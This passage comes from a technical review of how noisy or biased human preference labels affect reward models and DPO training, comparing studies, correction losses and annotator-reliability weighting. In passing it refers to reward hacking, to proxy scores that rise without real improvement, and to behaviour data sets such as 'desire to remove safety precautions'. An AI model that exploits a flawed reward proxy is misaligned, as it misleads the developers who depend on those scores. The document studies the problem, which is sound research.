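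The corrupted models' own scores still rose as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This rise was inevitable, since adding responses can never lower the highest score, but the warning is still useful because a developer who watches only that score could not tell a good reward model from a useless one. However, the judge was trained on the same data set, HH-RLHF, so any bias towards length in that data counted as quality. Wu also did not run full reinforcement learning.

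### Why studies disagree about robustness

An older experiment appears to show much greater damage. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise posts and hold conversations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used a larger reward model to generate the correct preferences and evaluate the results.

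According to the paper's abstract, a ten-percentage-point increase in noise can lower the win rate against the starting model by 30 points. In the detailed results, drops of 20 to 30 points occur only above 40% noise. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowers the win rate by less than ten points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 30-point figure without limiting it to noise above 40%.

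Wu's accuracy results follow a similar pattern, with modest losses at label error rates up to 30% and severe ones near 50%. The number of labels needed quadruples as the error rate rises from 30% to 40%, and again from 40% to 45%, which helps explain the steep fall.

The studies seem to disagree about whether the type of error matters. Gao and colleagues compared random flips, errors that were more common on close pairs, and errors in the underlying scores, and found no significant difference at the same noise rate. But in their simulation of close pairs, each label was still more likely to be right than wrong, as with annotators who struggle with hard pairs. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which resembles annotators all making the same mistake on hard pairs.

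The starting data also differ. Gao and colleagues relabelled every pair with their larger reward model, so by definition their data had no errors until they added noise. HH-RLHF already contained errors, and estimates of the error rate vary widely. Wu estimates 10 to 15%, based on 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. The earlier formula for turning agreement into an error rate gives 24.5% from the same figure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. At a starting error rate of 24.5%, swapping the labels on 16.3% of pairs at random would raise the total to only 32.8%, because some swaps would correct existing errors.

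Im and Li (2025) offer a more general explanation in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* Their theory predicts that training withstands random label flips when there is plenty of data and the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are far apart. They flipped labels in data sets about particular AI behaviours and trained Llama models on them. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" (separation of 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B) than for "desire to remove safety precautions" (5.1).

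The same labels can also be harder for one model than for another. On the second behaviour, separation was 3.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 for an instruction-trained version of the larger model, and robustness increased in the same order. This may be why Gemma kept more of its margin than DeBERTa in Wu's experiment, though Wu did not measure separation.

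### Repeated and soft labels

Labelling each pair several times reduces independent errors, but labelling more pairs can be a better use of the budget when new pairs are easy to generate. At an error rate of 15%, under the formula for label cost, 300 pairs labelled once are worth about 147 error-free labels, while 100 pairs labelled three times and combined by majority vote are worth about 77. Repeating labels on part of the data is still useful for measuring how much annotators disagree.

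A project can also keep the disagreement by training on soft labels. If seven of ten annotators choose A, the target for A becomes 0.7 instead of 1. This assumes that the project wants the model to learn how the votes split. If the other three chose B only because it was longer, the target includes their bias toward length.

Annotators can express uncertainty by saying how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that training on such graded preferences made the reward model's confidence more accurate and greatly reduced its large-margin errors. The grades are most useful if annotators mean roughly the same thing by "much better".

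Projects with one vote per pair can use label smoothing, a cruder form of soft label that treats every label as, say, 85% likely to be right. This discourages overconfidence but does not undo random flips. In the first example, flips reduced an 80% preference to 71%, and smoothing would reduce it further, to about 65%.

### Reliability weighting

Some methods give more influence to annotators who seem reliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α for each annotator together with the reward:

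P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r_A − r_B)))

A positive α means the annotator's choices tend to agree with the learned reward, and an α of zero means they are unrelated to it. A negative α means they oppose it, so the method in effect reverses those choices.

Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with models that give each annotator a fixed flip rate. For a score difference of 3, a flip rate of 15% and an α of 0.5 both give about an 82% chance of choosing the better response. For a difference of 6, the chance is 85% with the flip rate and 95% with the α. A fixed flip rate better describes an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button, while a low α better describes one who struggles only with close pairs.

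The trust method needs most annotators to be reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone cannot be used to tell which half of a divided pool is right. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method found the correct sign for the rewards about 99% of the time. These tests used artificial annotators, and the larger experiments involved controlling simulated robots.

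Like Dawid-Skene, the method would therefore favour a majority that shares a bias, and could even reverse the minority's votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates each annotator's reliability and also gives more weight to pairs with high agreement. It reports better results than widely used methods, but this approach would also favour errors that everyone makes. Removing annotators whose ratings vary, as in the PluriHarms analysis, could similarly bias the labels if the people who remain are stricter rather than more accurate.

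### A loss that corrects for random flips

Another remedy is to change the training loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Chowdhury and colleagues propose

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

Here L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with that label reversed.

Suppose the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.80. Its ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is correct and 1.61 if it is flipped. At a flip rate of 15%, the corrected losses are −0.07 for a correct label and 1.91 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted by 85% and 15%, is 0.22, the same loss that error-free labels would have given.

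The correction works only if e is right. Training with an assumed flip rate e moves the model's prediction towards

recovered p = (observed p − e) / (1 − 2e)

If annotators' labels favor one response 71% of the time and the label error rate e is 15%, the true preference is 80%. A developer who assumes an error rate of 25% would estimate 92% instead, and one who assumes 30% would get 102.5%, which is impossible. In that last case, training would push the two responses' scores apart without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the error rate is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, which could mislead if the held-out labels share a bias with the training labels.

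Correcting all pairs with a single flip rate also gives wrong estimates when error rates depend on content. Suppose two pairs each have a true preference of 80%, but annotators flip none of the labels on the first pair and 30% on the second. The observed preferences are then 80% and 62%. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 15% gives 93% and 67%, which is too high for the first pair and too low for the second.

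The correction worsens a bias that has already reversed the order. In the earlier example, length bias reduced A's share from 60% to 45%. The 15% correction would lower it further, to 43%, because the method widens the lead of whichever side is ahead.

Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' average length, how much their lengths differ, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's reward scores. Pairs with an estimated rate near 50% have almost no influence on training, and above 50% the method can learn the opposite of the recorded label.

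This is more realistic, but the guarantees depend on each other. The proof that the method recovers the correct preferences assumes accurate flip rates, and the proof that it learns the flip rates assumes a model that already predicts preferences accurately. The method can also learn that annotators make more mistakes when response lengths differ, but not that they favour long responses, because its features include how much the lengths differ but not whether the chosen response was longer.

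### Recent results with artificial and human labels

Random and length-related errors also had different effects in experiments. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after adding either random flips or flips that favoured shorter responses. When length-related flips affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO.

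Their own method, GAPO, remained the most accurate. It makes a small change to the model that lowers the average margin in a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the least weight had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% of the fifth with the most. GAPO therefore also gave low weight to many pairs whose labels had not been flipped.

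GAPO's advantage was less clear in a second test with Mistral-7B. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, with a correction for length:

| Method | No added flips | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| GAPO | 35.7% | 27.8% |

GAPO scored higher both with and without the flips, but its score fell slightly more with them, by 7.9 points compared with 7.0. Dr.DPO scored 27.4% with the flips. Results vary by about a point between training runs, so the difference between Dr.DPO and GAPO is too small to show which did better.

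Tests on unaltered human labels are less common. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used crowd workers' preferences about simulated robot movements, including some from a pool of 100 annotators. Its reward model combines four specialised parts, on the assumption that people judge movements by different criteria. The model had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. This suggests that a single set of criteria may not be enough to model real preference data, but it does not show whether differences between annotators came from their values, mistakes or the labelling screen.

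### How reference errors limit measured accuracy

Errors in test labels also distort evaluations. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers and is right on a share a of items, while the reference labels are right on a share r. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A judge that is right on 90% of items scores 74% against labels that are right on 80%, and a perfect judge scores 80%. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between judges. A second judge that is right on 85% of items scores 71%, so a real gap of five points looks like three. Detecting that smaller gap takes almost three times as many items.

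A judge can score above the 80% limit if it makes the same errors as the labels. This can happen when the judge is a model whose wrong suggestions the annotators adopted. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of items, and the reference labels are wrong on all of those too. It matches the labels on the 80% of items where both are right and the 15% where both are wrong, so it scores 95%. The judge with 90% true accuracy and independent errors scores 21 points lower.

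If r is known and errors are independent, a researcher can work backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

The correction then turns a measured 74% into the correct 90%. It turns the 95% into an impossible 125%, which is a sign that the judge and the labels share errors. Shared errors do not always push the result above 100%, so they can go unnoticed.

This limit helps interpret Wu's small losses in accuracy. With the original labels, DeBERTa matched about 67% of the HH-RLHF test labels. If 24.5% of those labels were wrong and the errors were independent, the model's true accuracy would be about 84%, and a perfect model would score 75.5%. Measured losses of 0.9 and 4.5 points would correspond to true losses of about 1.8 and 8.8 points. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from errors in the test labels.

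The limit also casts doubt on the estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong. If those errors were independent of a model's errors, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels, but DeBERTa matched more. Either the estimate is too high or DeBERTa learned some of the same errors.

Preferences that annotators share can also affect comparisons between language models. Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that controlling for length substantially reordered a ranking of models based on crowdsourced human votes. Some of the reordering may have come from removing a real preference for detail.

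### Artificial flips and real annotator effects

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly flipping labels as a standard way to imitate human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. This imitates accidental errors reasonably well, but it is a poor imitation of annotators with different values or an interface that leads everyone towards the same response.

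In the artificial experiments, random errors at moderate rates often leave most of a ranking intact, but consistent errors at the same rates can do much more harm. These experiments do not measure how large or consistent errors are with a particular annotator pool, item order or interface.

Some direct evidence shows that real labelling conditions affect trained models. Classifiers in the tweet study differed according to the screen used to collect their training labels, and models of emotion gained more from context when annotators had heard the clips in their original order. Both studies involved classification or rating rather than preferences between chatbot responses. MultiPref found that labels differed between experts and crowd workers and that win rates shifted slightly, but these results do not establish that a reward model would learn something different from each group.

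To test directly how interface design affects reward models, researchers could train three models on the same preference pairs. The first would use labels collected on a plain screen, the second would use labels collected on a screen that displays source counts, and the third would use plain-screen labels from different annotators in the same pool. All three would then rank pairs with verified answers, including some where the better response cites fewer sources. The difference between the two plain-screen models would be the baseline for judging the effect of displaying source counts. The same design would work for annotator expertise or presentation order.
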